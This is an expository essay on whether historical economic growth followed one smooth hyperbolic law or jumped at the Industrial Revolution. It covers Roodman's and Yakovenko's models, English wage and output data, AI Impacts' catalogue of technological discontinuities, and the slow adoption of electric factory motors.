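Roodman also tested his model against constant exponential growth and overwhelmingly rejected constant growth. But few people believe that the economy grew at one rate for 12,000 years. Garfinkel pointed out that the more serious rival is a single step up in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution, which this comparison does not test.

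### Too slow for the nineteenth century, too fast for today

In his most informative test, Roodman fitted his model to the data up to 1700, simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. He repeated this for other dates, each time using only earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those forecasts drew on data that included the fast growth before those dates. Since 1990, output has been low relative to the simulations four times in a row.

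If the model were right, each result would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of its predictions, regardless of the previous one. The chance that three given dates in a row would all fall in the top tenth is one in a thousand. In his Open Philanthropy post, Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model implies. He thought critics of Kremer should look for this kind of patterned error. It suggests that something changed around the Industrial Revolution that a smooth law with independent shocks does not capture.

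The recent misses matter more for the forecast. In a rough calculation that ignores decay and the random shocks, the time left until infinity is 1/(B·g), where g is the growth rate. An infinity in 2047 was 28 years away in 2019, so with B = 0.55, growth in 2019 would have had to be 6.5%. That is about twice the recent rate of roughly 3%, and well above even the 3.7% average for 2000 to 2019. On the same curve, output would grow by 69% between 2019 and 2026, compared with 23% at a steady 3% a year.

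The gap arises because the equation sets the growth rate from the size of the economy, regardless of how fast it has actually been growing. With B kept at 0.55, starting from 3.7% growth in 2019 moves the predicted date of infinity to 2068, and starting from 3% moves it to 2080. Both dates fall outside Roodman's margin of 16 years, so even someone who accepts his value of B has good reason to expect a date later than 2047.

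### Yakovenko's change of regime

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, combined smooth acceleration with a sudden change. He fitted population, not output, and assumed that its growth rate has two parts:

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

N is population, and T and C are constants. While population is small, the first part dominates and growth is roughly exponential. As population rises, the second part comes to dominate and the curve becomes a hyperbola with B = 1.

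For the years before 1700, the body of the paper gives T as 2,800 years, but the abstract gives 2,080. Only 2,800 is consistent with the other results. Yakovenko found that the two parts of the growth rate are equal at 390 million people, so C equals T times 390 million. He gives C as 1.09 trillion, which makes T about 2,800 years. The abstract seems to have two digits swapped. With T at 2,800 years, population at first doubled about every 1,940 years. Growth became visibly faster than exponential after 3000 BC, but so gradually that the curve would not have reached infinity until the year 3130.

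That curve falls far below the data after 1700, so Yakovenko fitted the same equation again with new constants. The two curves cross in 1693. Switching to the second curve there raises the growth rate from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year and moves the date at which the curve reaches infinity eleven centuries earlier, to 2030. On this reading, von Foerster was right about the recent hyperbola but wrong to extend it back to the time of Christ. The ancient acceleration was real but too slow to lead to a takeoff anywhere near the present.

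Yakovenko attributed the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, partly because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose almost linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. The date of the change, 1693, is too early for this explanation. As Garfinkel noted, coal mattered little for growth until the nineteenth century, and the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas likely caused much of the earlier population surge. The date is also just the point where two fitted curves meet, rather than the date of an observed event, and the population figures on both sides of it are partly guesses.

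Population fell below the new curve after 2000. To keep it finite, Yakovenko replaced the distance to 2030 in the formula with a square root:

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

With C at its post-1700 value of 263 billion, the formula gives a population that peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and declines as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. The steep fall after 2030 comes from squaring the distance from 2030, which makes the curve symmetrical, and not from data about births or deaths.

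The predicted peak was already too low within two years of publication. World population was about 8.3 billion in November 2026, four years before the predicted peak. The World Bank counts that Yakovenko used are slightly lower than the UN's, but the difference is too small to make the forecast correct. Population is growing at about 0.8% a year, roughly twice the rate his formula gives for 2026. Yakovenko wrote that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings, which is fair for the slowdown itself. But his full description uses seven adjustable constants and still failed to predict the next few years accurately.

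### The date on the axis

Yakovenko found the date of the singularity by plotting 1/N against time on linear axes. If B = 1, the points fall along a straight line, and the singularity is where the line reaches zero. Many other charts of long-run growth plot output or population against the number of years before a date chosen in advance, with both axes logarithmic. A hyperbola becomes a straight line on such a chart if the chosen date is its singularity. Hanson used 2050, which he called somewhat arbitrary. Roodman used 2050 in his paper and 2047 in his post, and on both charts farming and industry look like small deviations from a long, straight upward line.

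Some of that smoothness comes from the axis. Changing the date hardly moves the ancient points, since AD 1 is about two thousand years before any plausible choice. It moves the recent ones a great deal. The year 2019 is 11 years before 2030, 28 years before 2047 and 81 years before 2100. The slope of the line at any point equals the growth rate multiplied by the years left, so the same growth also looks steeper if the chosen date is later. With Roodman's output figures and 3.7% growth in 2019, three dates give these charts:

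| Chosen date | Share of the width for 1700–2019 | Average slope since 10,000 BC | Slope in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 49% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 2047 | 42% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2100 | 32% | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The world economy seems to have slumped in recent decades on the first chart, but to be surging ahead of its long-run trend on the last. With a date of about 2070, recent growth would look normal. A reader who sees only one of these charts cannot tell whether the economy is ahead of the trend or behind it.

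The chosen date also affects the estimate of B. Yakovenko cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted population data with curves that reach infinity in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The exponent, 1/B, was 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. All three curves fitted the data up to 2000 reasonably well. Someone who had tried only 2040 might have concluded that the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population.

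Roodman is less open to this criticism than most, because his date of 2047 came from the fit. But because that date is the one that best fits the data, the straightness of the resulting chart is not additional evidence for the model. Plotting 1/N avoids choosing a date but gives a straight line only if B is 1. For B = 0.55, the equivalent plot is 1/y^0.55. Hanson also plotted the growth rate against the size of the economy, which requires neither a date nor a value of B. That chart is much noisier and shows more clearly how little can be learned from the early data.

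### One law or a few jumps

Because the early data are so weak, much of the argument between Garfinkel and Christiano in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* was about which view to favor by default. Christiano favored a single law with random shocks because it is simpler. A model with three exponentials has more constants to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong, and any particular set of constants is less likely in advance. He had also found that two unrelated curves spliced together often fitted simulated histories well, even though each history came from one smooth but random process.

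Christiano thought the data since 1500 were strong evidence against three exponentials, because growth sped up over several centuries instead of switching from one rate to another. Garfinkel answered that a change from farming to industrial society could take centuries and follow almost any path, especially as it spread from country to country. That is plausible, but it makes his view hard to refute, since nearly any rise in growth after 1500 would fit it. He thought the most likely alternative was irregular growth within each era, held below a rough ceiling, rather than neat exponentials.

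They also differed on whether to weight the evidence by centuries or by doublings. In Roodman's series, output doubled about 15 times between 10,000 BC and 2019. Roughly seven of those doublings happened in the 11,500 years before 1500, and the rest in the 500 or so years since. If every century counts equally, nearly all of the record comes from the farming era, when any acceleration is hard to see. Christiano argued that each doubling should count equally, because an economy tends to speed up on a timescale set by its current doubling time. By that measure, the modern acceleration makes up most of the evidence. This weighting is reasonable if growth follows one law, which is the point in dispute.

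Garfinkel argued for a break less from the figures than from how much industrial societies differ from farming ones. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education, modern finance and organized research, and most farming societies had none of these. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, because if each varied independently, their combined effect would be gradual. Garfinkel answered that these causes changed within the same few centuries, and that economic historians see causal links between them.

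Much of Garfinkel's paper tests whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. Roodman objected that what matters for a singularity is whether B is above zero, and Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question. His result for the years before 1700 can't settle it, because the range of −0.2 to 0.5 includes both no acceleration and almost as much acceleration as Roodman found.

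Christiano did not trust the exact dates from Roodman's model because it treats each shock as independent. A period of stagnation is more likely to follow stagnation than to follow a boom, and allowing for this would widen the range of possible dates in both directions.

Roodman disputed the idea that growth in jumps makes a future explosion less likely, and Hanson's own figures support him. Hunting multiplied output by about 480 before growth became 246 times as fast, and farming multiplied it by about 190 before growth became 144 times as fast. A smooth curve through these steps would have B of about 0.9, which is higher than Roodman's estimate. If the jumps continued, a mode that doubled output every two weeks might last four months, and the next mode might last a day. Hanson expected physical limits to end the sequence within decades.

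Garfinkel thought the episodic view lowers the odds, but not by much. If the growth rate has already jumped twice, he would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions. The odds fall further if farming brought only a one-time rise in population density, because industrialization would then be the only jump on record.

The smooth and episodic views differ more sharply about how much warning to expect. With B = 0.55 and initial growth of 3.7% a year, growth takes about 31 years to reach 10% and another 12 to reach 30%. In Hanson's illustration, nobody can detect the new mode in the growth figures a year before it becomes noticeable, and six years later it has transformed the economy. Slow growth since 1990 is good evidence against an explosion on Roodman's schedule, but it is very little evidence about whether one of Hanson's jumps is near.

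## Records of the Industrial Revolution in England

Estimates of world output before 1800 are too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped. England has much better records. Its landlords, employers and parish clerks recorded six centuries of wages, rents, baptisms and burials, so economists can follow the first industrial economy through its transition. In their current estimates, growth started well before the steam engine and sped up much more gradually than Rostow thought.

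### Separating productivity from plague

Wages alone are a poor guide to progress. English laborers earned far more in 1450 than in 1300, mainly because plague had halved the population and left more land for each survivor. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, removed this effect to estimate productivity, meaning how much the country could produce from given amounts of land, labor and capital. In their simplest model, employers pay a worker what that worker adds to output:

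W = (1 − α)·A·(Z/L)^α

W is the daily wage adjusted for prices, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. The constant α measures how steeply wages fall as more people work the same land. Anyone who knows wages, population and α can solve for A.

They estimated α from the Black Death of 1348, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to English wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, when England tried by law to hold wages at their old level. This gave α = 0.70, so doubling the workforce cuts wages by 38% and halving it raises them by 62%.

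Between 1300 and 1450, England's population fell and wages rose. Over the next 150 years, both changes reversed, and by 1630 population and wages were almost exactly the same as in 1300. If productivity had risen in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages were higher than they had previously been at the same population, a sign that productivity was growing.

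The full model adds capital, random plagues and a population that responds to income. In this version, productivity did not grow from 1250 to 1600. It then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity would double in roughly 350 years at the first rate and 140 years at the second.

The estimate of zero growth has a margin of error of about 1% a decade either way. Kremer's population series implies productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well within that margin. The English wage data are therefore consistent with the very slow early growth that a smooth acceleration requires. The later growth estimates are also uncertain, with ranges of 1% to 4% and 3% to 8% a decade. In all versions of the model, 1600 is the most likely starting date, but in the simplest version there is only a 59% chance that growth began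 before 1640.

The model also lets the average growth rate change exactly twice, once at some point between 1550 and 1800 and once in 1810, a date that Bouscasse and colleagues fixed in advance. It would therefore show even a gradual acceleration as sudden jumps. When they divided the simplest model's results into more periods, growth rose gradually, from 3.2% a decade in 1600–1640 to 4.2% in 1640–1680 and 4.5% in 1680–1810.

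Other wage and population series give similar results. Allowing for changes in the number of days people worked raises the two later rates to 3% and 6%. The size of the second increase is less certain. In a Hoover Institution essay based on an earlier draft of the paper, Steinsson gave rates of 3% and 4% and called the acceleration minimal, but in the published version the rate more than doubles.

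The economic historian Gregory Clark, whose wage data Bouscasse and colleagues used, averaged changes in wages, rents and returns on capital and found that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They attribute part of the difference to an error that created a false drop around 1540 in the best-known version of Clark's series. Their estimate is also more consistent with the evidence from farming, where another historian found even larger gains.

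### Land becomes less important

England had about 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. With α at 0.70 and no other change, that increase would have cut wages by more than half. Wages were instead higher at the end of the period. The simplest model can explain this only if productivity grew by 19% per decade after 1810. Adding capital to the model reduces the figure to 16%, and letting land become less important reduces it to 5%.

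Before steam power, most energy came from the land, as food for people and draft animals and as wood for fires. Coal removed the limit that land had set on the energy supply. Energy use in England and Wales rose from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850. Coal's contribution rose twentyfold, while that of all other sources combined less than doubled.

Bouscasse and colleagues used land rents to measure the decline in land's importance to production. If land had remained as important, rents should have risen sharply as workers and machines multiplied, but they rose only modestly. The model therefore implies that a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before the Industrial Revolution but by only 0.29% in 1860. With the 1860 values, doubling the workforce would have cut wages by about 27%, compared with 38% before the Industrial Revolution.

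Much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution therefore came from the removal of land as a bottleneck rather than from faster improvement in general. This is partly a matter of labels, as Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge, since a simpler model counts the same change as productivity growth. But this kind of gain has a limit, because land's importance can't fall below zero.

The change may also have begun earlier than the model allows. Coal supplied about a tenth of energy in 1560 and half in 1700. The model holds land's importance constant until the 1760s because data on capital are lacking. Some of the growth it counts as productivity after 1600 may therefore have come from coal.

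### Three estimates of output growth

Output depends on the number of workers and machines as well as on productivity. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British output that seemed to confirm a sudden Industrial Revolution. In their estimates, output per head grew more than three times as fast after 1785 as in the rest of the eighteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later revised the figures downward, and a team led by Stephen Broadberry then built an annual series from the output of farms, industries and services.

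Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, gives growth rates based on Deane and Cole's work. The other figures in this table come from Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2011), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, with some periods combined:

| Period | Deane and Cole | Crafts and Harley | Broadberry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
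| 1700–1760 | – | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1760–1800 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1830–1870 | 2.5% (to 1860) | – | 2.5% |

In the oldest estimates, yearly growth more than doubles around 1800 and then stops rising, much as expected after a take-off. In the newest estimates, growth rises in every period, with the largest increase after 1830.

The main reason for the revision was that Deane and Cole had adjusted nineteenth-century incomes with an unsuitable price index. A well-known index of industrial output was also flawed, because it covered only 56% of industry and was scaled up to represent the whole. This in effect doubled the weight of cotton and iron, the two fastest-growing industries.

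The newer figures also have weaknesses. For example, Broadberry's team assumed that domestic service grew in line with population. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, reports a dispute over cotton prices that could raise the estimate of annual growth between 1760 and 1801 from 1% to 1.4%. He also notes that critics complained the first revisions mostly rearranged Deane and Cole's raw data.

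Even within a single data series, the pattern of growth depends on how one measures it. Broadberry and colleagues calculate growth rates for five successive periods. When they measure between individual years, the rates rise in steps, at 0.66%, 0.83%, 1.57%, 1.59% and 2.49%. The rates rise steadily when they compare ten-year averages instead, at 0.55%, 0.93%, 1.65%, 1.85% and 2.38%.

The revision also means that Britain was richer before growth accelerated than previously thought, because it lowered estimates of growth but hardly changed estimates for the mid-nineteenth century. According to Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, Deane and Cole estimated that output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831, while Crafts estimated only 29%. Crafts's figure implies that income per head in 1760 was about 45% higher than Deane and Cole believed. Deane herself later called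 the acceleration "an evolutionary rather than a revolutionary development".

Britain must have become that rich earlier. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, by Broadberry's team, found that output per head doubled between 1270 and 1700. This is hard to reconcile with zero productivity growth before 1600, since growth of 2% a decade after that adds only about 22% by 1700. More working days per year and more capital could explain part of the difference, because both raise yearly output without productivity growth. But the two studies probably also disagree about how stagnant medieval England was.

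### Rostow's take-off

Rostow's theory requires investment to have reached 10% of national income in the two decades after 1783. Broadberry and Alexandra de Pleijt have since estimated British investment back to 1270. VoxEU's *Capital and economic growth in Britain, 1270–1870* reports that the share rose substantially, but much more gradually than Rostow suggested. Domestic investment barely reached 10% by the 1860s, some sixty years after his take-off should have ended. Including overseas investment brings the total to only 14%.

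Rostow's date holds up better than his mechanism. Crafts's figures do show faster growth from the 1780s, with capital stock growth doubling from 0.7% a year in 1760–1780 to 1.5% in 1780–1800 and output growth rising from 0.85% to 1.48%. But capital growth doubled again after 1830, to 3%, so the earlier change wasn't Rostow's decisive break. Broadberry and de Pleijt also found that rising productivity did more than extra capital per worker to raise output per head. Crafts concludes that growth accelerated slowly, with "no Rostovian take off".

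Mokyr gives an arithmetical reason why total output could not have jumped, even though growth in a few industries rose abruptly. Cotton output grew by 1.4% a year before 1760 and by 7.6% a year over the next four decades, but cotton and the other modern industries were a small part of the economy. If a modern sector makes up a tenth of output and grows by 4% a year while the rest grows by 1%, total growth starts at 1.3% and takes 74 years to reach 2.5%, when the two sectors are equal in size.

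### Too slow to notice, too fast to last

British output would have doubled in about 105 years at the growth rate of 1700–1760, and in 28 years at the rate of 1830–1870. Between 1730 and 1850, the midpoints of those periods, the growth rate nearly quadrupled and the economy grew about fivefold. If the growth rate g depends on output y as g = s·y^B, this implies a B of about 0.8, higher than Roodman's 0.55 for the whole world.

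If growth had stayed on that curve, British output would have become infinite around 1900. Instead, output grew by 1.9% a year between 1873 and 1913 and by 2.1% between 1924 and 1937. Growth reached 3.4% after the Second World War and fell to 1% between 2007 and 2016. British growth looks roughly like a single step up to a higher but uneven rate. The step took more than a century for output growth and about two centuries for productivity growth.

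A person living through the Industrial Revolution would have had trouble seeing the step change. Output per head grew by about 0.3% a year between 1700 and 1830, or roughly 20% over sixty years. Real wages for building laborers fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was rising. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this to rapid population growth. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that labor's share of national income changed little, which is evidence against another common explanation, that the gains went to the owners of capital. He did find that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their earnings.

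Some people did notice the new industries. In 1814 the Scottish merchant Patrick Colquhoun wrote that the progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". But Mokyr points out that in 1815 nobody could have known whether this progress was temporary. According to Wrigley, Adam Smith thought Britain was following the path of the Netherlands, where growth had stalled in the eighteenth century.

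Earlier golden ages in Greece, Rome and Song China had also faded. The model of Bouscasse and colleagues shows how such an age could last for centuries. When incomes doubled, population growth rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so the added population took a very long time to erode the gains. Productivity growth of just 3% a decade could eventually double wages, which would slowly fall back if that growth stopped. In 1800 it was reasonable to expect Britain's prosperity to fade too.

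Britain's growth rate nearly quadrupled over 120 years, which was only a little longer than output took to double at the start of that period. If a future transition kept that proportion and started from 3% growth, it would take about 27 years. It might not keep that proportion, but the Industrial Revolution is less reassuring than its length in calendar years suggests.

### Two regions and one total

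Figures for world output can make a regional change look later and more sudden than it was. If one region starts with 1% of world output and grows by a constant 2% a year, while everywhere else grows by a constant 0.1% a year, world growth speeds up as the faster region's share of output rises.

| Year | Fast region's share of output | World growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6% | 0.2% |
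| 200 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 300 | 74% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 95% | 1.9% |

World growth rises about sixteenfold in four centuries, mostly between years 100 and 300. On a chart of the past 10,000 years, this would look like a jump. A historian with only the world total might look for a great invention around year 200, although nothing special happened then. The real change came at or before year 0, when the fast region began to grow but was still too small to affect the total.

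Individual regions also changed, first Britain and then the countries that industrialized after it. Britain produced about 3% of world output in 1700. If its growth had suddenly risen from 0.7% to 2.5%, world growth would have risen by 0.05 percentage points, far too little to detect in reconstructed data. World output in 1820 was higher than Roodman's smooth model predicted, but that doesn't show when or how abruptly the first industrial economy changed.

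### A singularity in the past

The Singularity may already have happened, if growth sped up once and then leveled off. The statistician Cosma Shalizi proposed this in a 2010 blog post, and DeLong developed it in Equitable Growth's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. Before about 1800, DeLong argues, an economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning. Since then, most people in rich countries have moved from growing food and making things by hand to teaching, nursing, entertaining and organizing one another. He divides the change into a British century, from 1750 to 1870, that opened up the possibilities, and a second stage, up to 2010, that set the pattern for everyone else.

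The Industrial Revolution fits von Neumann's use of "singularity" to mean a break in human affairs. A farmer in 1700 could hardly have imagined an economy in which almost nobody farms. DeLong thinks much of the remaining change consists of other countries catching up. When he wrote, at least a quarter of the world's people still lived much as their preindustrial ancestors had.

One such change doesn't rule out another. In 1600, someone with perfect records for England would have seen 350 years without productivity growth and might have concluded that it never happens. That forecast would have failed within a generation, and the earlier figures would have shown no sign of the change. The fairly steady growth since the 1870s is equally weak evidence that growth will never speed up again. But a single past transition is also a poor basis for predicting a second, so the case for a second depends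 on whether anything happening now could cause it.

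## Sudden jumps and slow adoption in single technologies

People who expect a second industrial revolution usually expect a particular technology to cause it. A technology can improve suddenly and still take decades to change the economy, so the speed of improvement and the speed of economic change need separate evidence.

### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) searched the history of technology for sudden improvements. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from readers, friends, social media and a bounty, and found some by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They left about fifty of these uninvestigated or unfinished, often for lack of data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

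AI Impacts measured each jump in years, as the time the old trend would have taken to make the same progress minus the time it actually took. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of a hundred years or more large. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real break, and labeled the jump robust if it was.

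Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Many of these came from sparse or noisy records. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them one by one:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
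| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
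| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

The size of a jump depends on which curve one fits to past progress. AI Impacts normally assumed linear or exponential progress, which puts the Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. Shipbuilding then slowed, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

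### The atomic bomb and penicillin

Nuclear weapons made one of the largest jumps. In Grace's rounded figures, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful in about a thousand years, doubling about every 500 years. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, or 2,250 times as powerful as the previous best. That increase is just over 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the old rate.

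Explosive power per dollar may not have improved with the first atomic bombs. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $335 million and was as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT, which comes to $16,800 a ton. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project among the nine bombs built by 1946 raises this to $111,000 a ton. The $16,800 figure rests on an anecdote about an admiral asking a pilot whether he knew what his bomb had cost. The comparison also favors TNT, because its price leaves out the casing and the aircraft. A large bomber of the time carried less than ten tons, so delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken more than two thousand flights.

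AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. The bomb is weak evidence for this, because its timing depended on when fission was discovered. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the United States tried to build one almost as soon as it realized it could, so the rough match in price with conventional explosives may have been partly luck.

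AI Impacts found that penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses. Deaths fell steeply in the 1940s, but the fastest drop came slightly before penicillin was broadly used. The previous drug had worked about as well in patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant to take. Penicillin continued a run of rapid improvements in treatment. Not long before it, doctors were still treating syphilis with mercury, and some had begun to infect patients with malaria on purpose. This result covers only syphilis, and penicillin may have made a bigger difference to other diseases.

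### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends had a large and robust jump. That share overstates how common such jumps are in technology generally, because the researchers chose cases that people already thought were sudden. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes. He judged each one mainly by reading its article and found big jumps in 12. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in 50, or 8%. In the comments, an AI Impacts investigator said the group had already studied seven of the technologies Sempere considered plausible cases of a big jump and had confirmed three. This roughly supports his guess, though the sample is tiny. His list still has a bias of its own,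 since an encyclopedia's history of technology is more likely to include inventions that made a dramatic difference.

### Where the jumps came from

Several of the ten events involved a threshold. The first airplanes were no faster than ocean liners. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could have flown the Atlantic at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Planes became faster every year, but this had no effect on the Atlantic record until 1919, when one could fly the whole distance. The record speed then rose about fourfold, reflecting sixteen years of improvement at once. Intercontinental missiles also had to pass a threshold. A missile that coasts most of the way must be launched at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first success was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Anyone following rocket speeds could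 have predicted this jump.

New physics explains the sudden jumps in bombs and superconductors. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but then a ceramic was found to superconduct at over 90 kelvin. Other jumps happened because someone was willing to spend money on an extreme design. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the steamship Great Eastern mainly because he thought it was a good idea, and its owners never filled its holds.

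Users often cared more about other features than the one that broke the record. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps in each of 16 product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, compared with 0.7 in each of the other 22 trends. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. While it worked, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

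Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress, which matter more for a takeoff than the jumps themselves. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change came with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before one change and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace made this comparison quickly and thought someone should check it. Some of the overlap is automatic, since the first point on a much steeper line usually lies well above the old line.

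### Whether the pattern applies to AI

The two AI trends in the collection were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess programs were never more than about four years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was also only a few years ahead, though the trend before it covered only two years.

The main difficulty in applying this research to AI is that it measures jumps in years, so AI could transform the world without ever making a large jump by this test. Explosives doubled in power every 500 years, so a single extra doubling counts as a 500-year jump. If a measure of AI doubles every year, a hundred-year jump requires a hundred extra doublings, which is an improvement by a factor of about 10^30. One reader of Sempere's post considered a hypothetical AI project that spent a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much as the largest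 projects of the time. It would have been less than four years ahead of the trend in computing used for AI.

Other readers disagreed about the language model GPT-3. One called it a nearly perfect example of continuous progress, because it predicted text about as well as its builders' formula had implied. Another replied that a model can be on trend in predicting text and still make a jump in reasoning or writing code. A third thought the whole exercise was almost useless, since with enough hindsight one can find a smooth trend behind anything. He suggested asking whether a change was sudden for the people it affected, as the arrival of European ships was for the Aztecs, even though the ships had improved gradually.

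Sempere put the chance of a large, robust jump in AI at about 30%, but admitted that he had not derived the figure in a principled way. The thresholds at which AI can do whole jobs seem a better guide to sudden jumps than any base rate. A program that can do 95% of a job still needs a person working with it, and the benefits of its earlier improvements may arrive suddenly once it can do the rest. But AI will probably cross these thresholds at different times in different jobs, so total output would change more gradually than any one occupation.

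### Electric motors in old factories

The standard example of slow adoption is the factory motor. The economic historian Paul David compared it with the computer in *Computer and Dynamo*, an essay about why rapid innovation had brought disappointing gains in productivity. David, quoted in *The dynamo the computer and chatgpt*, noted that people in 1900 were as far in time from Edison's first power stations as his readers were from the first microprocessors.

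According to Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. The table combines his productivity figures for American manufacturing with shares calculated from the horsepower data that Atack and Bateman give in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*:

| Decade | Motors' share of factory horsepower at the end | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
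|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 5% | up 15% | down 10% |
| 1899–1909 | 25% | up 14% | down 15% |
| 1909–1919 | 55% | up 12% | down 18% |
| 1919–1929 | 82% | up 72% | up 52% |

Motors went from a twentieth of factory power to more than half without any increase in productivity growth, which then shot up in the 1920s. (Devine counts power slightly differently and gives motors 78% in 1929.)

The early motors made little difference because factories used them like steam engines. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. The first electric factories kept the shafts and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, manufacturers gave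 each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy ceilings to hold up shafts, so they could be light, single-story buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work.

Manufacturers were slow to make these changes because their old plants still worked. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that replacing them usually wasn't profitable until the 1920s, when investment in new factories boomed. Electricity had also been expensive, and its price fell substantially only after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced small generators inside factories.

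Rising wages, as well as electricity, contributed to the surge. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labor scarce, and by the 1920s hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use workers more efficiently. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, reports that productivity growth in manufacturing, after allowing for labor and capital, rose from 0.5% a year before 1919 to 5.3% afterwards. David and Wright estimate that individual motors contributed 2.4 percentage points, or half of the increase.

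*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that factories that switched to electricity raised their output and productivity compared with those that didn't. It attributes the delays partly to power transmission and financial markets, so the slow progress was not all due to factory owners failing to see what motors could do.

### Steam and computers

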